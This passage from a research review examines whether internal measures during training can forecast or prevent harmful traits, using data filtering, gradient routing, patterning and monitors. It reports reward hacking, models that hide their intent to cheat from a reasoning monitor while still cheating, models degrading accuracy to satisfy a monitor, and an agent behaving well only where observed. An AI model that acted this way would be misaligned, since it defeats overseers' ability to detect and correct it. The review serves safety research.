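In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) predicted reward hacking in much smaller models, about the size of GPT-2, trained with a reward model based on human preferences. Abahana counted a change between two checkpoints as reward hacking if the reward for an answer rose while an outside judge's score fell. The predictions used earlier scores, the reward model's uncertainty, how far the model had drifted from its starting point, and the length and variety of its answers. They had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning that for a random pair of cases, one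 that turned into reward hacking and one that didn't, the predictor gave the first a higher risk 82% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

The predictor is less impressive as an alarm, because reward hacking made up only 6.6% of the test cases. At the reported setting, it caught 79% of those cases, but about five in six of its alarms were false. The same prompts and training runs could appear in both the training and test data. Some of the success may also be regression to the mean, since an answer that happened to get a high score from the judge is likely to score lower next time. The predictor used no inputs from the internal activity of the model being trained.

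The most useful forecasts were also made without looking at the model's internals. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded how often a small model's attempts at each coding problem were correct, cheating or neither during training. They used ten such runs to build a simulator of how each kind of behaviour spreads, then predicted when a model about seven times larger would cheat in at least half its attempts. The typical error across eight unseen training set-ups was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for running each set-up five times and extrapolating from the results. They then used the simulator to choose a better order for the problems, which allowed training to continue 96.6% longer before cheating took over. The method needs earlier runs on the same problems and a reliable way to detect the cheating.

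EleutherAI estimated how likely a model was to use various exploits by giving it the start of a line of reasoning that might lead to each one. Early in training, the estimates were far too low, but their trend perfectly predicted which exploits would later emerge. The researchers caution that this prediction task may not resemble real training.

### When training affects the monitor

A warning sign can lose its value if training rewards the model for avoiding it, as Hubinger feared would happen with signs of deception. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the plan in its reasoning, so anyone relying on that reasoning would have seen an improvement.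 Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. Deng and colleagues cite the same risk as a reason to predict cheating before training instead of penalising it during training.

Models can also satisfy a monitor by getting worse at the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore counts a run as a failure if the model's answers fall below half their original accuracy, and treats the drop as a way of hacking the monitor. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that developers also put optimization pressure on a measure when they use it only to decide when to stop. If they repeat a run until the persona reading looks good, they may choose a model whose problem the reading misses.

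An internal measure may be more informative if nobody trains against it. When Beigi and colleagues closed the loopholes by switching to a full set of tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the score for the three underlying abilities hardly changed. After they restored the loopholes, regular cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the cheating rate alone that the problem was gone.

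Developers would need to set limits for a measure beforehand, monitor it, intervene when the model exceeds the limits, and test the model again. Barez and colleagues found no published system that does all of this at scale. Wang and colleagues proposed using features as an early-warning system, but their experiments used models they had deliberately made misaligned. Their most direct advice to developers was to check the accuracy of the data used near the end of training.

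### A theory of development or a good probe?

Most of these results depend on a probe, which measures a trait that somebody has already named. A persona vector is the difference between two averages, which researchers can compute without knowing when or how the trait formed. The simulator of reward hacking does model how a trait develops, but only as a change in behaviour.

Nadaf tested an idea close to singular learning theory, that fine-tuning might move a model along the persona directions so easily because the loss is unusually flat along them, growing as *w*⁴ rather than *w*². He estimated the exponent at 2.00, the same as for random directions, and confirmed that the method could detect an exponent of 4. The loss curved about seven times as strongly along the persona directions as along the random ones, so the two sets differed in ordinary curvature but not in the kind of flatness that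 the theory emphasises. He measured only selected directions in one model and did not estimate the local learning coefficient over the course of fine-tuning.

A probe is least useful for a trait that nobody has thought of. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. A researcher could have read through those 100 and become suspicious, but the team still relied on a test for a harm they already knew about to find out which features caused it.

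## Changing what a model learns by changing its training

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from a change they want inside a model and calculate a change in the training data that should produce it. This is the "writing" half of the plan that Timaeus, where both work, described in 2025. For some simple behaviours, nobody yet knows what change in training would produce them. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should draw women in each profession as often as employment statistics report them. Neither matching the training pictures to the statistics nor any other known training method achieves this.

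### From a wanted structure to the data

A susceptibility measures how much a property of a model responds to a small change in the data distribution. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. In a neural network, the property might be the local learning coefficient λ of the whole model, or how much the loss rises when the weights of one attention head vary.

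For small changes, the effects add up:

change in properties = χ × change in data,

where χ is a table of susceptibilities. Here is an invented one with two properties and two kinds of text.

| Property | One more unit of repeated phrases | One more unit of code |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | +2 | +1 |
| Bracket matching | 0 | +1 |

Suppose a developer wants to raise bracket matching by 1 and leave copying unchanged. Adding a unit of code raises both by 1, so the developer should also remove half a unit of repeated phrases to cancel the increase in copying. Wang and Murfet solve the same kind of problem for far larger tables. When many data changes would work, they choose the smallest. Some internal changes can't be made this way because no available change in the data would produce them.

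Filling in the table doesn't require retraining the model for each kind of text. As when estimating λ, the researchers sample many weight settings close to the trained ones. For one attention head and one token, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(rise in total loss from varying the head, loss on the token − average loss).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Here, a positive covariance means that the settings that damage the model most are also unusually bad at predicting this token. Giving the token more weight in training would make those settings less probable, so χ is negative.

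Like the stage-finding work, the method relies on an unproven link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

### Speeding up and preventing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the 3-million-weight language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. Earlier work had measured how the model's attention heads responded to individual tokens and looked for the main patterns. The second most important pattern linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet scored tokens on this pattern, then multiplied the loss on tokens strongly associated with induction by zero, one, two or four. They trained four new models with each weighting.

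With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of two or four, they formed earlier and performed induction more strongly. Control models, trained with the ordinary weighting, usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of four often had three.

This is good evidence that the chosen tokens drive the circuit's formation. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find them, because none of the four weightings selected tokens by a simpler rule, such as choosing every token that completes a repeated pair. Simple edits can also change a model's structure. In another experiment, the researchers inserted long runs of closing curly brackets into the text by hand, and the model came to organise the brackets by how many came before each one, as it already did with spaces.

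The reweighting also had effects beyond induction. Models trained with a weight of zero had the highest loss on ordinary text, and their responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets changed. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed to measure a checkpoint. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities with less computation. They have not yet tested either idea on a large model.

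A developer would also need a finished model before using this method. Wang and Murfet took the susceptibilities from a model that already had induction heads, then trained new models from scratch with data weights fixed in advance. They hope eventually to adjust the data while a model trains.

### Choosing between two rules

Their second experiment is closer to an alignment problem, because the training data fit both a right rule and a wrong one. Small transformers had to decide whether brackets were correctly nested, as in "(()())". The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets of each kind. The omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

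Both rules fit the data perfectly, so in theory a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training sequences that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 sequences in 30 trained models, then compared the three models that had most clearly learned nesting with the three that had most clearly learned counting.

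Two recognisable types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". In "almost equal" sequences, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the closing brackets are ahead for much of the sequence, as in ")))(". Both rules reject both types, so extra copies give the model no explicit evidence about which rule is right. The researchers predicted that adding almost-nested sequences would push models towards counting and adding almost-equal ones would push them towards nesting. They trained 100 models on each dataset.

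| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | 0.497 |

Both predictions were right about the direction. With more almost-nested sequences, λ rose for the nesting models and hardly changed for the counting models, as intended, and all 100 new models learned to count. With more almost-equal sequences, λ fell for both kinds of model, and further for the nesting models, although it was supposed to rise for the counting models. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a theory of very small changes, because they had replaced about a third of the original sequences.

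The method was also much better at producing the wrong rule than the right one. A developer could have used it to make models more likely to check nesting, but would still have had to test each model to find out which rule it had learned.

### Leaving a subject out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a simpler change to the training of much larger models. They removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compared these with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. They tested what the models had learned with a public set of questions on knowledge that is related to biological threats but relatively harmless in itself.

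The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9% of the more selective collection used at the end. In the milder version, they used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final collection and removed about 5% of that collection. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

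The filtered models did about as well as the control on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the biological questions, they scored at the level of guessing when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The study by O'Brien and colleagues provides some evidence, missing from earlier arguments for acting during training, that early changes are harder to undo than later fixes. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

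The filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering may not protect models that can search the web. A post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such passages together. The models were also weak by current standards, and multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of whether someone could use a model to cause harm.

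O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about the subject, expecting this to make the filtered models even harder to retrain. It brought no convincing improvement and often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier in "Deep Ignorance" catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. To discard less harmless text, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). They tried to prevent models from learning medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while still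 letting them learn the neighbouring subject of biology. They either hid the medical tokens from the model or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. A model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical loss of the largest model trained with hidden tokens, and about 1/30 to match that of the largest model trained with document filtering. Loss can exaggerate the benefit of token filtering, because the method acts directly on the tokens being predicted. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and did only slightly worse in biology.

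Filtering was more effective in larger models, though Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. After the same refusal training, models trained with hidden tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, so their lack of medical knowledge did not make them harder to train to refuse. They also did not become noticeably more likely to refuse other requests.

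Interpretability played a small part in this. The researchers used about 600 features from a sparse dictionary to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a low-compute classifier on the labels. However, classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse.

### Directing learning into chosen weights

Any filter will miss some documents. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) propose controlling which part of a network learns something, so that developers can delete that part afterwards. During training, they block some gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) depending on the example. Shilov and colleagues' version reserves a small set of weights for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of example differently.

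| Training example | Weights the model uses | Weights that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method can work even when many unwanted examples have no label. Cloud and colleagues think that once the reserved weights contain useful features for a subject, the model also uses them on unlabelled examples. Those features already reduce its errors, so training puts less pressure on other weights to learn the same thing. They call this "absorption". In a small model trained on children's stories, they tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed more of the ability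 than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

They then trained a model with 700 million weights, routing just 20 words and word fragments related to virology. They deleted the chosen region, repaired the general damage with a little fine-tuning, and retrained the model on two virology documents. Its loss on biological text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. The gap barely changed when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

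Shilov and colleagues tested their version of routing on a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. It removed more biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, but needed about 6% more computation to reach that performance. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning after either routing or strict filtering, compared with 13 million after an unlearning method applied once training was complete. Routing's advantage over strict filtering was therefore preserving more of the other knowledge.

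### When the target has no topic

All these experiments changed training without tracking how the models developed during it. O'Brien and colleagues chose documents by subject before training began, and Cloud and colleagues chose in advance which region of the model would hold unwanted knowledge. Even Wang and Murfet took their measurements from finished models and then trained new ones. The largest success therefore did not depend on developmental interpretability, and a company could copy it without understanding how abilities form.

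Defenders of the field can reply that filtering requires a target that people can name and find in a limited part of the data. Dangerous biology fits this description, but deception or bad generalisation may not. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They cite experiments in which filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes left models more vulnerable to certain attacks after safety training.

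A model can also learn bad behaviour from data that never describe it, as models did when researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code or number sequences. In a simple example, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent that moved around a grid, rewarding it for reaching a diamond and penalising it for reaching a ghost. On some squares they could not see which it had reached, and rewarded it either way. The agent learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could check and to seek nearby ghosts when they could not, a strategy that no topic filter could have removed.

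Gradient routing worked better. Using the cases they could check, the researchers trained one part of the network to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, then relied on the diamond part. With 5% of the squares under observation, this matched other methods that had six times as many under observation. The researchers still had to know which two behaviours to separate, and the task was very simple.

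Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filtering. They expect it to work against misalignment too, for example by removing stories about misaligned AI or information about how developers test models, but they did not try this.

The bracket experiment is the best argument for patterning here, because every training example fit both rules and there was no bad topic to delete. But someone who knew both rules could have solved the problem more easily by adding some of the omitted sequences with the correct labels. Patterning would be most useful to a developer who had models that generalised differently but could not collect the cases that distinguished them. For deception, the developer would need a deceptive model and a sincere one, and would have to know which was which. Wang and Murfet suggest another possible target, that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data,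 but a developer would then have to identify those patterns. The reply therefore shows that filtering has a limit, but not that patterning can overcome it.

Filtering training data by topic makes no use of the order in which the data is presented. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained on one task before another and stored the two in separable circuits. Researchers could then train the model to refuse requests in a more targeted way.

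### Effects on the data that remain

Removing data can change what a model learns from the data that remains. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing some people's personal information from the training data could cause the model to memorise other people's. Adding personal information could also increase memorisation of other people's, by a factor of about 7.5. Barez and colleagues explain that whether a model memorises a sequence depends on similar sequences elsewhere in the data. A company that deletes one person's data on request could therefore expose someone else's, and would miss this if it tested only for the deleted details.

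Borkar and colleagues also found that a model could start to reproduce personal information it had seen much earlier in training after encountering similar-looking information. This "assisted memorisation" was a factor in up to a third of cases in their experiments. A model that passes a privacy test at one checkpoint may therefore fail it at the next.

Biderman and colleagues report further evidence that timing matters. In one study, models absorbed new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training. In another, models gradually forgot early data unless it was repeated, and memorisation rose sharply at the end of training. Developers who have to include sensitive text therefore have a reason to choose carefully when in training to use it. But researchers still can't reliably predict which sequences a large model will memorise without training it in full.

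## What a convincing demonstration would need

To make training safer in the way Hoogland and colleagues hoped, someone has to foresee a problem and then change the training in a way that works. The main experiments tested different parts of this process. In the table, "acted on" means that researchers used what they knew to change what a model learned.

| What changed | Model | When found | Cause tested | Acted on | Safety relevance |
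|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form | Up to 13 billion weights | Afterwards | Yes, in one- and two-layer models | No | Low |
| A circuit for modular addition grows | One layer | Afterwards | Partly, by ablation | No | Low |
| Attention picks out grammar | BERT | Afterwards | Yes, by suppressing it | No | Low |
| λ levels off between stages | 3 million weights | Afterwards | No | No | Indirect |
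| Induction appears at a predicted step | Two layers | In advance | Partly, with models unable to learn it | No | Low |
| A "toxic persona" feature strengthens | GPT-4o | Afterwards | Yes, by steering | Only by repair after training | High |
| A coding model learns what it needs to cheat | 14 billion weights | Afterwards | Yes, by removing directions | No | High |
| Cheating spreads at a predicted rate | Seven times the size of the pilot model | In advance, from behaviour | No | Yes, by reordering problems | High |
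| A model counts brackets or checks nesting | Small transformers | In advance | Yes, by changing data | Yes, in new models | Indirect |
| Knowledge of dangerous biology never forms | 6.9 billion weights | Target chosen in advance | Yes, by filtering data | Yes | High |

Nobody in these cases changed a training run because of an internal signal that appeared during it. The researchers who filtered out biology data or altered the bracket data had picked their target before training started, so they needed no warning. The simulator of cheating comes closest to a forecast put to use, but its inputs were counts of correct and cheating answers rather than internal signals. The best accounts of how a mechanism forms come from tiny models learning harmless skills, and there is much less evidence about when harmful traits form in large models.

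This fits with Barez and colleagues, who judged in November 2026 that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings was retrospective, and that nobody had yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened. They say that work on persona vectors covers each step of the loop (monitoring, intervening and testing again) for fine-tuning, but they know of no published system that runs the whole loop at scale. In their version of the loop, developers also decide how to respond before a measure leaves its acceptable range, and keep checking afterwards that the problem does not return as training continues.

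### What hindsight adds

A researcher analysing a finished run can choose the measure, the alarm threshold and even the definition of the event already knowing the outcome. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers disturbed an image model's training by making its batches very small. Within 25 batches, their internal measure had moved away from its value in a healthy run, while the training loss still looked normal. They acknowledge that they set the thresholds afterwards and ran each condition only once. The model also improved after the early movement, so a developer who treated that movement as an alarm would have interrupted a run that was getting better.

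It is just as easy to define the event badly. Howe at first dated an ability to the step at which it reached half its highest score in the run. Nobody knows the highest score until the run is over, and in one Pythia model a late outlier distorted the date. Howe then switched to a fixed threshold, which an observer can apply during training.

To test a forecast for an individual training run, researchers need runs that differ in their outcome, and public checkpoints don't meet this need. Howe found that the previous-token head formed before induction in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. In OLMo 2, the head was already there at 1 billion tokens, when the model still gained nothing from repeated text. This is good evidence that the order is general. But the five Pythia models Howe examined shared a batch size and context length, and all acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens. Someone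 who guessed that figure for all five would have been right without measuring anything.

### Forecasting what a model will memorise

The earliest attempt to forecast a specific unwanted outcome concerned memorisation. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) imagined an engineer who has a few sensitive passages in the training data and wants to know, before paying for the full run, whether the model will memorise them. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then tried to predict what Pythia's 12-billion-weight model would memorise, using either smaller models or earlier checkpoints of the same model.

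| Predictor | Share of the full run's computation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-million-weight model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1.4-billion-weight model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9-billion-weight model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Early checkpoint of the 12-billion-weight model | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Later checkpoint | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Last checkpoint before the end | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

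Precision is the share of predicted passages that the large model memorised, and recall is the share of memorised passages that were predicted. The engineer cares mostly about recall, because a false alarm wastes a small trial run, whereas a miss means paying for a large model that leaks private text. If the final model would memorise 1,000 sensitive passages, predictions based on the 1.4-billion-weight model would miss about 446 of them. Biderman and colleagues call their results largely negative. They also corrected an earlier draft in which a programming error had made recall from checkpoints look much better.

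In the 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues write that checkpoints had predicted memorisation better than smaller models did. The corrected figures do not support this for equal amounts of computation, because the 1.4-billion-weight model caught slightly more memorised text than the early checkpoint and took less computation. The comparison is rough, since the checkpoint figures cover only text from the first part of training. A newer paper, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), helps explain memorisation but does not forecast it. It traces memorisation in Pythia to particular training steps and data, and finds that much of it happens very early, before the model has learned to generalise in basic ways.

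### Forecasting abilities by fine-tuning smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled abilities that current models lack altogether. When every available model scores at the level of guessing, there is no trend to extend. Their solution was to fine-tune weak models on the task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, meaning at an earlier stage of development, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. The more fine-tuning examples it gets, the earlier it succeeds. They fitted this shift with

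*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *D* is the number of examples and *E* the pretraining loss at which the ability appears. Take invented values of 0.05 for *k*, 1 for α and 1.80 for *C*. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples the ability appears at a loss of about 2.15, and with 100 at about 2.03. Extending the curve down to the five examples that fit in a prompt gives 1.88, which is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

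The team fitted the curve on checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. It could predict success on a broad exam and on school mathematics from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed (4.3 and 3.9 times ahead). On common-sense questions and judgements of grammar, it could predict only 1.9 and 2.3 times ahead. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted 1,000 times ahead for abilities that smaller models already had to some degree.

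These tests were also retrospective because the larger models already existed, although Snell and colleagues kept those models' results out of the fit. Their one real forecast was that a model built like Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no such model to test the forecast on.

The method uses only behaviour, and its inventors don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Developmental researchers could help find out. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2025 method for forecasting rare harmful behaviour once a model is in use. Researchers estimate how likely the model is to misbehave on each of a small sample of prompts, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to as many as 1,000 times more prompts. But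 this method applies to a model that already exists and doesn't predict what a model in training will become.

### A monitor tested on unseen data

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) probably ran the most careful test of an internal monitor for a harmful trait, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far each model had moved along these directions. They used four datasets to train the monitor to estimate the share of misaligned answers, with an alarm at 6%, then tested it on three other datasets.

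Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were misaligned by this standard. The monitor missed four of them and raised five false alarms, while a persona vector for malice missed eight and raised 64. But the monitor rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the change in behaviour four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it four times. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run full behavioural tests. It also needs recalibration, since it missed every misaligned checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model until they refitted it with data from that model. It failed on models that were misaligned from the start.

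### What to ask of an early warning

The simplest protection against hindsight is for researchers to record their prediction before anyone can know the result, including the measure, the threshold, the expected outcome and what would count as failure. Otherwise they can keep refining the test until it gives the result they predicted, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether this has happened. In work on memorisation, one group predicted that models would memorise later data more readily than earlier data, and found no effect. Others then refined the methods and confirmed the prediction. Biderman and colleagues present this in their position paper as good science, and it may well be, but a sceptic will want to know how many refinements people tried. Howe reported four occasions on which a result met a condition for abandoning a claim, and dated each prediction in a public code repository,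 though an outside registry would be even better.

A warning must also come early enough for the planned response. Howe's alarm went off about 84% of the way to induction, which left plenty of time in models that took most of their training to acquire it. Olsson and colleagues' large models acquired induction 1–2% of the way through training. If Howe's ratio held for a 47-day pretraining run in which induction appeared at 1.5%, the warning would come less than three hours ahead. That is enough time to save a checkpoint, but probably not to find and prepare different data.

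A convincing demonstration would also need to show what a developer could have learned by spending the same budget on behavioural tests. Howe has the most encouraging result on this point. Before induction appeared, the models got slightly better at repeated sequences, but the size of this early improvement had almost no relation to when the jump would come (a correlation of −0.03), while the previous-token head predicted the timing almost perfectly. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor may cost less to run than behavioural tests, since it reads the model's activity on 115 prompts without generating or grading any answers. But calibrating it requires many graded runs, and a fair comparison has to include their cost.

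Even a low false alarm rate is a problem when dangerous events are rare, because most alarms can be false. Suppose a training run has 200 checkpoints, one of which contains a dangerous event. A monitor that detects 90% of such events and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary checkpoints would raise, on average, 0.9 real alarms and 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be real.

| Ordinary checkpoints flagged | False alarms per run | Share of alarms that are real |
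|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 8% |
| 1% | 2 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised 218 alarms in its test, and 213 of them were right, but nearly half of the checkpoints tested were misaligned. If only one checkpoint in 200 were misaligned, the monitor's 2% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in five was right. A team that had to stop for each alarm would soon start ignoring them.

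Researchers should fix the false-alarm rate in advance and report it with the lead time, because a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, as *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* found. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) did this for sudden spikes in the training loss. The researchers chose thresholds on some runs, allowing two false alarms per 10,000 updates, and tested them on other runs. One rule caught 20 of 23 spikes with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. Over the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run, that rate would mean about 35 false alarms.

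Researchers can measure such rates only by repeating runs with different random seeds, including runs in which nothing bad happens. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised no alarm in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but a monitor that wrongly flags 22% of safe runs would still raise no alarm in 12 of them about one time in twenty. Howe's best alarm did not go off in any of the 33 models that could not learn induction, which rules out a rate above about 9% with about 95% confidence. Howe built those models by removing the repetition from their data or leaving out a layer, and suggests that companies could create a library of similar runs in which an ability is prevented from forming.

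Finally, the intervention must have a lasting effect. O'Brien and colleagues tested this properly by trying to teach their filtered models the missing biology. Beigi and colleagues stopped the cheating by closing the loopholes in their coding tests, but it returned when they reopened the loopholes. The intervention must also leave the useful skill intact, which Nadaf's removal of persona directions did not.

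### A test that could change minds

Fine-tuning is the practical setting for a full test because its runs are short enough to repeat. An independent organiser would prepare 80 runs on an open model with tens of billions of weights. In 20 runs, the data would produce an unwanted trait, which the organiser had confirmed in pilot runs. In the other 60, the data would change the model about as much but harmlessly. Nghiem and colleagues made a matched pair of harmful and harmless datasets by having GPT-4o write safe answers to the prompts in a dataset of dangerous sports advice. The organiser would not reveal the trait or which runs were harmful.

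Two teams would then get equal budgets, one for internal measures and the other for behavioural tests. They would see each checkpoint as the run produced it, and would have to raise or withhold an alarm before seeing the next. To succeed, the internal team would have to do all of the following:

- flag at least 16 of the 20 harmful runs before the trait showed in behaviour, with a median warning of a tenth of the run
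- flag none of the 60 harmless runs, which would show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below 5%
- give more warning than the behavioural team.

At each alarm, the organiser would copy the checkpoint. One copy would continue unchanged, and the other would receive a correction that the team had specified at the outset. Without the unchanged copy, the organiser could not tell a successful correction from a false alarm. The corrected models would have to keep 95% of the skill they were meant to learn. The organiser would then train them on the harmful data again, alongside models repaired only at the end of fine-tuning, and measure how long each took to relapse. A sceptic could propose other thresholds, as long as everyone agreed on them before the first run.

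A supporter should give up on early warning if the internal team, using measures it chose itself, warned no earlier than the behavioural team, and the models it corrected relapsed just as fast as those repaired late. The supporter could reasonably ask for one repeat with a different trait, but after a second failure it would be hard to argue that developers should pay for internal monitoring as an alarm. Studying training could still help explain finished models, as it did with class-selective neurons.

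### The founders' own standards

In July 2023, Hoogland and colleagues planned six months of "sanity checks", after which they expected to know whether the approach was viable. They would finish analysing transitions in a toy model, do the same for induction heads, and then study a range of models "from vision to code" known to contain circuits. At each transition, they would try to sort the weights into those that drove the change, those that expressed it and those that were irrelevant. In a funding proposal on the grants website Manifund, they expected six months to be enough to confirm that the programme was viable, and promised concrete new alignment techniques within two years. They did not say in either the plan or the proposal what result would have counted as failure.

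They met the first two goals more or less on time. Chen and colleagues published the toy-model analysis in 2023, and results on the stages in the two small transformers, including the formation of induction heads, followed in February 2024. Timaeus later reported distinct stages in transformers that learned to sort lists. The models studied are mostly small transformers, a narrower range than the plan described. Estimating λ for single attention heads helped locate changes, but it does not sort weights into the three groups.

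In early 2024, Timaeus named two uncertainties behind the work: whether singular learning theory was useful for deep learning, and whether structure in networks forms in phase transitions. The group has made progress on the first, since it can now estimate λ in models with billions of weights. The second remains open because λ is likely to show only the largest changes as separate stages.

The new alignment techniques promised by mid-2025 did not arrive on time. In its review of 2024, Timaeus still listed techniques that could meaningfully affect the safety of frontier models as work for the year ahead. The clearest candidate since then is patterning, which Wang and Murfet published in 2026 and have tested only on small models.

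## How much research investment it deserves

Until 2026, developmental interpretability cost little by the standards of AI research. The clearest records concern Timaeus, the nonprofit that grew out of the 2023 programme. Its first funding came through Manifund, which gives experts budgets to spend on projects they choose. Four of these "regrantors", including Evan Hubinger, gave $143,200 for the first six-month study (Richardson, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

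Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* (2024) reported that the group had raised $800,000 since October 2023 and asked Manifund's donors for another $670,000. The group received $80,680. Manifund also lists larger grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The second seems to combine two awards totalling $1,557,000 in Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). Together, these sums come to at least $4.4 million, not counting money from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

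The outside review *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimated in 2025 that 10 to 50 people worked full time in the area. Timaeus then had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. At the same cost per person, the whole field would have cost roughly $3 million to $16 million a year. These figures leave out many people who contributed evidence about training while working mainly on something else, such as the Anthropic team that studied induction heads. Mechanistic interpretability is much larger. Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* wrote that it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

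### How much of Resolution's grant counts

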